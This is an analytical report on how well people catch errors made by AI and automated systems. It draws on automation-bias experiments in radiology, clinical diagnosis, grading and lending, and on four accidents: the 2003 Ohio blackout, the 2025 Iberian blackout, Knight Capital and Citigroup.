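| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cost of a missed error compared with a false override | Best catch rate | Correct outputs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Equal | 83% | 5% |
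| 10% | Equal | 67% | 1.6% |
| 1% | Equal | 31% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50 times as high | 85% | 6% |

When one output in 100 is wrong and all errors are equally serious, even an ideal reviewer with this ability misses more than two-thirds of the errors, because objecting more often would spoil more correct decisions than it fixed wrong ones. If the bank's analysts checked all 10,000 decisions with this stricter threshold, they would catch 31 errors and spoil about 11 correct decisions, leaving 80 errors instead of 228. The last row shows that high stakes, as with a missed brain bleed, justify objecting more often.

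Real reviewers don't calculate a threshold and may adjust too little or too much. Their ability may also fall as their attention fades. The software can also change how common the problem is among the cases a reader sees. If it sorts mammograms so that one list contains far more cancers than usual, radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they flag an abnormality, according to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*.

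### Radiologists with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

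The first two columns of results below come from the study. The last column combines them, using the formula for errors after review and the AI's 30% error rate.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong | All ratings wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
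| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but still left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. The other two groups gave more wrong ratings than if they had accepted every suggestion, even though the AI was wrong almost a third of the time.

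Deference to the AI doesn't fully explain these results, because all three groups also changed nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists changed about 20% of the correct suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones, so their *s* is roughly zero, compared with about 0.8 for the very experienced group. These values somewhat understate ability, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category is counted as having missed the error. Still, telling the radiologists to trust the AI less would probably have made them overrule more correct suggestions too.

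No group rated the mammograms without the AI. If the radiologists would have rated about 80% of the 12 misleading cases correctly on their own, the wrong advice lowered the inexperienced group's accuracy by 60 percentage points. If those 12 images were harder than the rest, the drop was smaller.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides the missing comparison, though on a small scale. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in a blood vessel, and on some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as one. Inexperienced readers correctly rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

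When there was no aneurysm, inexperienced readers saw something suspicious in 23 of 30 readings with the AI and 11 of 30 without it, so the false marks account for about half of the mistakes made with the AI. The most experienced readers resisted the marks completely, which is encouraging, but there were too few of them to show that experience generally protects people, and the radiologists in Dratsch's most experienced group were badly misled. These results cover only false alarms, and an AI that fails to mark a real aneurysm may affect readers differently.

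### Biased models and fluent advice

A reviewer might catch more errors if the machine showed how it had reached its answer. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

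The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians in the experiment also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model. The age-biased model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. A clinician who noticed that the colours were on the bones instead of the lungs had good reason to ignore the prediction.

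Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore reduced the loss by about 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a similar result from 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding images that highlighted the important areas raised it to 88.5%, a further increase too small to distinguish from chance. The highlighting shows which areas influenced the prediction, but the reviewer still has to judge whether those areas are relevant.

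Language models give explanations in words, which are easier to follow but can make a wrong answer sound convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

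Doctors who received only sound recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors who received some flawed ones. The second figure covers all six cases, three of which came with sound recommendations. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, they were right in about 62% of the cases with flawed recommendations.

That 62% is not a catch rate, because doctors who never read the flawed advice had no error to catch. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The trial also had no group without AI and no group without the course, so it can't show how doctors would have done alone or whether the training helped. It does show that doctors with 20 hours of training could still be misled by bad advice they were free to ignore. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating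 Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 doctors, ChatGPT-5.1 and the same number of flawed cases.

Doctors can be misled by a wrong AI classification even when they see patient outcomes that contradict it. The psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues gave doctors an AI that labelled fictitious patients as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to a treatment. All the patients responded equally, and the doctors could see who recovered, but they still judged the treatment less effective for the patients labelled less sensitive. Digital Health Insights reports that doctors made the same mistake in a second experiment, where the treatment did nothing, and that they did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study.

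### Marks, jobs and loans

Medical cases are often ambiguous, so a doctor may follow wrong advice because the right answer is hard to find. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, removed this difficulty by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers and a list of which were correct. Every exercise came with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

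The study measures how far the teacher's mark is from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Mark of 5 shown to the teacher | Average distance from the fair mark if a colleague gave it | If an algorithm gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label's effect on harsh marks was 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under a human label. The small difference for lenient marks could easily be due to chance.

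The mistakes that teachers left in place under either label matter more than the label itself. Even with the answer key, they corrected on average only about half of the error when the suggested mark was too harsh, and a little over a third when it was too lenient. Since every teacher saw a suggested mark, the experiment can't show how close to the fair mark teachers would have come without one.

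Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence in an algorithm, but the evidence for this is weak. The teachers answered questions about the grader's ability only after giving their own mark, and they rated the algorithm as less able than a human colleague in both situations. The effect of the AI label appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, more educated and more confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

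In lending and hiring, an error may be visible only as a pattern across many decisions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this with 1,411 bank and human resources staff in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). People playing job applicants first did as many sums as they could in five minutes, and people playing loan applicants decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

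About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and showed them the model's grades for gender and nationality on the screen.

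Even so, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those working alone had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model the professionals discriminated against women. Human oversight did not cancel the model's bias, despite the explicit warning.

Yet the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and they earned no more with it than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their participants as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards them. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups. In later interviews, participants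 asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI.

As with the underwriters, counting disagreements would mislead a bank, because these reviewers often disagreed with the machine and still picked up its bias. A single choice between a man and a woman also shows no obvious error. A bank would have to compare many decisions to find the bias, which a reviewer who sees one pair at a time can't do.

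### How AI can help people who miss its errors

These findings are compatible with evidence that AI makes people more accurate on average. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that helps reviewers check debt claims when the defendant has not responded to the lawsuit. The assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. Reviewers made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address.

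An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and is right about 950 of them.

| Correct readings | The 950 scans the AI gets right | The 50 scans the AI gets wrong | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Radiologist with AI | 900 | 15 | 915 |
| AI alone | 950 | 0 | 950 |

The AI helps the radiologist with 140 scans and misleads them on 25, so accuracy rises from 80% to 91.5%. A study that reported only this rise would not show that the radiologist did much worse with the AI on the 50 scans it got wrong. A planted-error experiment limited to those 50 would make the AI seem harmful. The AI alone gets 95% right, so the radiologist's review adds more errors than it removes.

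In Jabbour's study, without heatmaps, the ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. As a rough estimate, a hospital using a mixture of the two would gain accuracy on average as long as fewer than about one prediction in five came from the biased model. Even then, patients over 80 could be harmed if the bad predictions all concerned them.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.23, a small effect.

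These averages combine two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same kind of participants and interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. People sorting pictures of birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone, barely better than guessing, and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In signal detection terms, such people have a higher *s*.

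The experiments in the meta-analysis varied widely and were all published between January 2020 and June 2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so adding a reviewer may now reduce accuracy more often than it did then. The meta-analysis also covers only tasks that researchers could score, and about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. On tasks such as writing or drawing, people and AI together did slightly better than either did alone, but this could be due to chance.

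Reviewers can also fail to benefit from a machine's output because they trust it too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own opinion as independent evidence. If both are based on the same shadow on an image, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

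This is compatible with the results on automation bias, because a reviewer with little ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones will accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones. Dratsch's radiologists accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected nearly a fifth of the correct ones. Whether a study emphasises too much trust or too little depends partly on how often its AI is wrong. If the AI is nearly always right, most of the mistakes reviewers can make are rejections of correct outputs.

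### No comparable test for grid operators

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment that gives grid operators wrong AI advice and measures how often they catch it. The closest work comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) studied a program that recommends how to keep the grid within its limits if a piece of equipment fails. They recorded how long the operator took, how many changes they made and how far the grid exceeded its limits. A chest strap measured variation in the operator's heartbeat as a sign of mental effort, and questionnaires measured trust. They tried the method on one pilot participant, which is too few to estimate a catch rate. A companion study, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*,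 compares performance with and without the program.

TenneT's control room already uses the GridOptions tool. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) write that it reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance by showing evidence for and against several options. Their paper, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, is about designing the tool's next version and does not test this claim. The claim is plausible because an operator who has to choose among options can't just click "accept", but comparing the options won't reveal a faulty forecast if they all rest on it.

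Grid experiments are also harder to score than mammogram experiments. Wenskovitch and colleagues point out that there is usually more than one good way to prevent an overload, so an operator who rejects a recommendation may be choosing an equally good alternative. In a simulation, researchers could still plant recommendations that leave a line over its limit and count how many the operators carry out. Until somebody does this, evidence about grid operators has to come from other professions and from accidents.

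### Do laboratory results apply at work?

Experimenters plant many errors to have enough to measure. The AI was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's main set of mammograms, and the Pakistani trial put errors in half of the cases for one group. No hospital would keep using a program that was wrong that often. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns that Dratsch's figures can't be generalised directly to practice, partly because of the error rate and partly because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system.

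The unrealistically high error rate in these experiments probably makes reviewers seem better at catching errors than they would be at work. For the bank's analysts, the best catch rate falls from 83% when 30% of outputs are wrong to 31% when 1% are wrong. Dratsch's radiologists saw 10 correct suggestions before the first wrong one. A radiologist using a good commercial program might see hundreds of correct suggestions before a wrong one, and so have more reason to trust the next one.

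Higher stakes should make reviewers more careful. The radiologists in the experiment knew that no patient would suffer, and the Greek teachers' reward for completing the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity. The bank and human resources staff had only a few euros at stake. In the calculation above, counting a missed error as 50 times as bad as a false override more than cancelled the effect of errors being rare. It is unknown whether real stakes affect tired professionals that strongly. High stakes can also make it harder to overrule the machine, for example if a doctor expects to be blamed for ignoring a correct warning.

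Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. An experimenter can attach a wrong category to a mammogram that any radiologist would normally rate correctly. Real programs probably make many of their mistakes on faint or unusual tumours, which are difficult for people too. Reviewers would then catch fewer errors than in the experiment, but the AI would cause less of the harm, because reviewers would have missed many of those tumours anyway. Other natural errors are absurd and easy to catch.

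Working conditions also matter. A radiologist at work may have earlier scans, the patient's history and a colleague to ask, which a short experiment may not provide. The radiologist may also have a long queue and be near the end of a shift. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make real teachers rely more on an algorithm or judge more independently.

Large trials in ordinary clinics avoid most of these problems, but they usually measure the final result, as MASAI did, without showing how often readers caught the software's mistakes. The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice pulls professionals, including experienced and trained ones, towards wrong answers, but they don't reliably show how large the effect is in any particular workplace. A hospital that used Dratsch's 45.5% in its own referral rule would be relying on a figure from five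 radiologists working with a simulated system that was wrong far more often than the hospital's own.

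## What do blackouts and trading accidents show about stopping a machine in time?

Unlike experiments, accidents involve real stakes and errors that nobody planted. Investigators have reconstructed two blackouts and two trading accidents in enough detail to show what people knew and when. None involved machine learning, but the people had the same job as anyone who oversees an AI system. To intervene, they had to notice that something was wrong, understand what it was, have the authority to act, and act in time.

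### Ohio, 2003: alarms that went silent

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, got stuck in an endless loop and stopped issuing new alarms, without showing an error message. About two hours later, cascading failures left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Most of the timeline below comes from NERC's final report on the causes, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*.

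| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stops | They see no new alarms |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a shared line that has briefly disconnected | They have no alarm for it and dismiss the report |
| 14:54 | A second computer server fails, and support staff begin to restart the system | Support staff don't tell them |
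| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:08 | The servers are running again, but the alarm software is not | Support staff haven't tested the alarms |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more lines touch trees and disconnect | Soon afterwards, they begin to suspect the alarm software |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth major line disconnects, and failures spread beyond Ohio | It is probably too late to stop the cascade |

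The operators had other evidence. FirstEnergy's ordinary displays still worked and would have shown the missing line to anyone who looked for it, but the operators relied on alarms to know where to look, and the control room had no map board or similar overview that would have made the loss obvious. Their neighbours also phoned to report problems. NERC concluded that the operators would have been more receptive to these calls if they had known that the alarms had failed. Instead, an operator who had to choose between a colleague's report and a screen showing no alarms believed the screen. This is an error of omission, like those in Skitka's cockpit experiment.

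The lack of alarms was also evidence that the software had failed. More than 90 minutes passed before the operators suspected it, and on a typical day they would have received scores of routine alarms in that time. If alarms arrive at random, one every two minutes on average, the probability that none arrives in a given 15 minutes is e^(−7.5), or about 1 in 1,800. People are bad at noticing that something has stopped happening, especially when they are busy, but a simple program could have detected the silence long before the first line failed.

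MISO, the region's reliability coordinator, was also supposed to be watching the grid, but its software for calculating the grid's state had failed to find a solution since early that afternoon. MISO's substitute tool used outage records that nobody was required to keep up to date. With accurate data, it would have shown a dangerous weakness on FirstEnergy's grid as early as 15:10. PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, saw a possible overload on the fourth line at 15:48, but the two coordinators had no effective procedure for handling problems near their shared boundary.

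FirstEnergy had an hour between the loss of the first line and the loss of the fourth. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the official US-Canadian investigation found that the company could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. Cutting off a city on purpose is a hard decision, and the operators would have needed more than a few odd phone calls to know that things were bad enough to justify it.

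NERC listed the causes of the blackout as overgrown trees, the lack of any system for detecting the software failure, the support staff's silence, and the missing test after the restart. It deliberately left out the software failure itself. This is a useful way to think about oversight, because software will sometimes fail and a company can decide in advance how it will find out. A full test would have exposed the dead alarms at 15:08, almost an hour before the cascade.

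Since April 2018, almost 15 years after the August 2003 blackout, NERC's standard TOP-010 has required transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies control-room staff when the alarm processor fails. One method is to send a test alarm every minute and have a separate program raise a warning if it doesn't arrive. The requirement covers only failures of the alarm processor, and a test alarm can arrive on time even when the measurements behind the real alarms are out of date.

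### Spain and Portugal, 2025: 84 seconds

The blackout of 28 April 2025, a failure of voltage control, left people far less time. Lines that carry little power tend to raise the voltage. Operators can lower it with *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, and power plants can absorb reactive power too. In Spain, control-room staff connected and disconnected the reactors by hand.

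The sequence below combines Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* with a presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, titled *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators reduce exports and reconnect lines, which calms the swings but raises the voltage |
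| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France opens and the system collapses |

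No AI was at fault. The equipment disconnected to protect itself from high voltage, although some of it disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. When such a plant cut its output or disconnected, it absorbed less or none, the voltage rose further, and the next plant disconnected.

Operators could see that the day was unusual. Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN (2026), describes visible voltage fluctuations that morning, to which the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, responded. But the companies running the local networks had no data on the actual output of small generators, mainly rooftop solar panels, as pv magazine reports. The final voltage rise was also too short to count as a voltage violation on the European scale for grid incidents. A violation must last more than 30 seconds,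 and the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for only 16, according to the extract in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

At 12:32, about 58% of the capacity of Spain's reactors was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the others only minutes earlier, which was the right response while the swings were pulling the voltage down. To reconnect them, someone had to see the voltage rising, decide which reactors to use and switch them on.

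EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that in one ten-minute period on the day of the blackout, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and changed two settings on the direct-current link to France. That is 24 actions, one every 25 seconds. At that pace, they could have switched two reactors between 12:32:00 and the first big disconnection at 12:32:57, but only if they had recognised the danger at once.

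Working so fast creates its own risks. Control room software typically checks for hidden dangers every five to fifteen minutes, so a grid that changes every 25 seconds has changed again before the results arrive. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage during the morning, and warns that this many can leave operators unsure of the state of the grid. It could not establish which tools the Spanish control room had or what they displayed.

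Earlier in the day, Red Eléctrica's operators had more time to decide whether to start extra power plants that could control voltage. In recordings that EPRI reviewed, they mentioned a shortage of such plants in the south and cited the market's merit order, which ranks plants by price, as an obstacle to getting more. The recordings don't show whether the operators thought they were allowed to depart from that order. EPRI also found no public explanation of why nobody had called on hydroelectric plants, which other grids often use to calm such swings.

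Iberdrola and Endesa, two large electricity companies with plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review and supplied much of its data, so they had an interest in who was blamed. ENTSO-E's panel found that some conventional plants had not controlled voltage as the rules required, but it did not assign liability. Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that the plants it had brought online for technical reasons were sufficient for voltage control. After the panel's final report, Red Eléctrica insisted that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

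According to Power Magazine, the panel recommended that grid companies control the reactors automatically. Enlit reports a softer recommendation, that companies analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach. The recommendations are voluntary. Automating reactors doesn't require AI, since a local controller can compare the voltage with a threshold and connect the reactor. France's RTE already does this with about half of its equipment of this kind, according to EPRI. Engineers have to choose the thresholds carefully, or the reactors may switch on and off repeatedly and make the voltage less stable.

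The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the blackout, but they don't show whether the existing reactors would have been enough if they had switched automatically. Other automatic defences acted that day but failed to stop it. Relays disconnected customers as designed when frequency fell, but this scheme was meant for a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers can push the voltage up further.

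### Knight Capital: noticing without understanding

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the router went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

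In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The function had counted the shares it bought and stopped when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. If it was switched on again, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

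Knight had a chance to find the mistake before it did any harm. From 08:01 on 1 August, before the market opened at 09:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff then noticed large positions building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The limit wasn't connected to the router. If the positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed $2 million in about a second.

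People noticed the problem, but nobody could quickly tell where the trades came from because trades from several sources went into the same account. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse because those servers then ran the old function as well.

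In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, nearly 19,000 for each order. A check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault almost at once. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some shares and having sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

The technicians had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They had reason to hesitate, because the router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and disconnecting it would have halted legitimate business too. Even so, the expected losses favoured disconnecting early. The fault cost Knight about $10 million a minute on average, or $100 million in ten minutes. If ten minutes offline would have cost $2 million, an invented figure, disconnecting was worthwhile if the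 chance of a serious fault was above 2%. Staff who could see unexplained positions far over the limit had reason to think the chance was higher than that. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have let them stop the fault without understanding it.

Knight also had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised it for preventing only an exact repeat, without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

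### Citigroup: a check that gave the expected answer

The Citigroup trader who typed $58 million into the wrong field on 2 May 2022 checked the order before sending it but missed the error. According to the FCA's notice, the trader had entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index, each worth $7,684.40. Another field was supposed to multiply the units by the price and show the order's value, but an outside data feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million.

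Other fields on the same screen displayed the true value of $444 billion, but the trader didn't look at them. The most useful of the 711 warnings should have shown the order's total value, but because of the missing data it showed only that the total could not be found. The same fault disabled both the trader's own check and the warning that might have revealed the mistake, much as one broken meter can give false readings to both a machine agent and the program that checks its proposals.

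| What stopped the orders | Value |
|---|---|
| Blocks on very large individual orders | $248 billion |
| Missing data and markets closed for a holiday | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions once selling had begun | $163 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | Most of the last $25 billion |
| Nothing (sold) | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls therefore stopped more than nine-tenths of the order by value, though the $7 billion was partly luck. They still let through a sale the firm had never meant to make. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had blocked such orders if their total value exceeded a limit, by then $4 billion. The same block in London would have stopped the entire order. London had a control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far, but staff had loosened the limit from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it.

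The human monitors did worse than the automatic ones. At 08:48, eight minutes before the order, the desk that normally watched such trades handed the job to another desk because staff were on leave. The replacement desk mainly watched clients' orders. Within six seconds of the start of selling, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on the monitoring system. The desk did not escalate them. Its staff were busy answering clients who asked why the market was falling, and they phoned colleagues and read the news to find out, although the desk's own alerts contained the explanation.

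Another monitoring team used software that filtered the 284 alerts down to eight. The team emailed the replacement desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, so it followed up four hours later.

The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07 in a different system, the firm's risk display, which showed a negative exposure of $800 million, growing quickly, instead of a positive one of about $1.1 billion. The trader went back to the order, found the error, and cancelled it at 09:10:30 after several attempts. Noticing had taken about ten minutes, and stopping the order took another three and a half. If the algorithm sold at an even pace, it sold about a quarter of the $1.4 billion after the trader had seen that something was wrong. A kill function that works at the first attempt is useful, but it would have prevented fewer of these sales than noticing sooner.

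Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million in addition to the FCA's penalty. Within two weeks of the accident, the firm had put a $4 billion block on the London desk and moved the price control back to 5%.

### Four ways to fail

| Case | What people could see | Time to act | What they did | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Working displays and phone calls, but no alarms | About an hour after the first line failed | Dismissed a warning and cut off nobody | Noticing |
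| Spain and Portugal | Hours of unstable voltage, then a sudden rise | 84 seconds at the end | Calmed the earlier swings, but couldn't reconnect the reactors | Time |
| Knight Capital | 97 emails, then huge unexplained positions | 90 minutes before trading, then 45 minutes of mounting losses | Searched for the fault and removed the good code | Understanding, and perhaps authority |
| Citigroup | A misleading total, 711 warnings and 284 alerts | Less than five minutes to prevent the market's fall | The trader cancelled after 14 minutes; the monitors did not act | Noticing by the trader, understanding by the monitors |

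A person can stop a machine in time only if noticing the problem, understanding it, getting permission and acting together take less time than is available. Operators therefore often run out of time because of an earlier failure. FirstEnergy had 112 minutes between the loss of its alarms and the point where the cascade became almost unstoppable, but its operators spent more than 90 of them unaware that the alarms had failed. In Spain the limit was physical, and from 12:32 onwards even an alert operator with full authority could have done very little.

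Each failure needs a different remedy. More training would not have connected Spain's reactors within a minute, and a faster stop button would not have helped FirstEnergy, whose operators didn't know there was anything to stop. Knight's staff needed a rule for disconnecting a system they did not understand. At Citigroup, fewer and better alerts might have helped the people monitoring trades, although a block on the total value would have made their attention unnecessary.

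Failures to notice and failures to understand can be hard to tell apart. EPRI raises the possibility that operators grow less sensitive to a violated limit after seeing it violated before without serious consequences. Spain's voltage had gone outside its limits many times before the blackout. An operator who thinks a high reading is normal sees it without recognizing the danger. Inaccurate software can also give operators false confidence. Before a 2023 blackout in Brazil that cut power to about 30 million people, the grid operator's computer models represented solar and wind plants inaccurately, and operators didn't know how much risk they were running.

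The evidence about authority is the weakest of the four. Neither the Knight order nor the Spanish recordings show anyone who wanted to intervene and had to wait for permission. Knight lacked guidance, which is a slightly different problem, and the Spanish operators may have had authority they didn't use. The Citigroup trader could cancel the order without asking anyone, and did so within minutes of noticing. This failure may also be harder for investigators to detect, because people who doubt their authority may never mention that they considered acting.

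The two trading accidents also indicate how much stopping sooner can reduce losses. Knight lost almost ten times as much as Citigroup. It built up unwanted positions about one and a half times as fast, lost about twice as much per dollar of those positions, and took more than three times as long to stop. If Knight had stopped after 14 minutes, as Citigroup did, it might have lost around $140 million at the same average rate. An automatic limit on its total exposure would have cut the loss much further.

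### What accident records leave out

Four failures are poor evidence of how often people fail, because investigators write long reports about accidents but rarely about days when an operator prevented one. Suppose an industry has 1,000 dangerous faults a year and people stop 950 of them. If all 50 accidents lead to public reports but only two of the successes do, people will have failed in 96% of the reported cases, even though they failed in only 5% of all cases.

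Some documented cases show operators acting in time. In December 2016, a line between Spain and France disconnected unexpectedly and power began to swing across the grid. Operators reduced the flow between the two countries, and the swings soon stopped. The swings were visible, and a known remedy was available at once. EPRI covers the event in a few sentences, whereas the final report on the 2025 blackout runs to 472 pages. The Texas operators who cut off customers in February 2021 also acted in time, though few people would call that day a success, since millions lost power in freezing weather.

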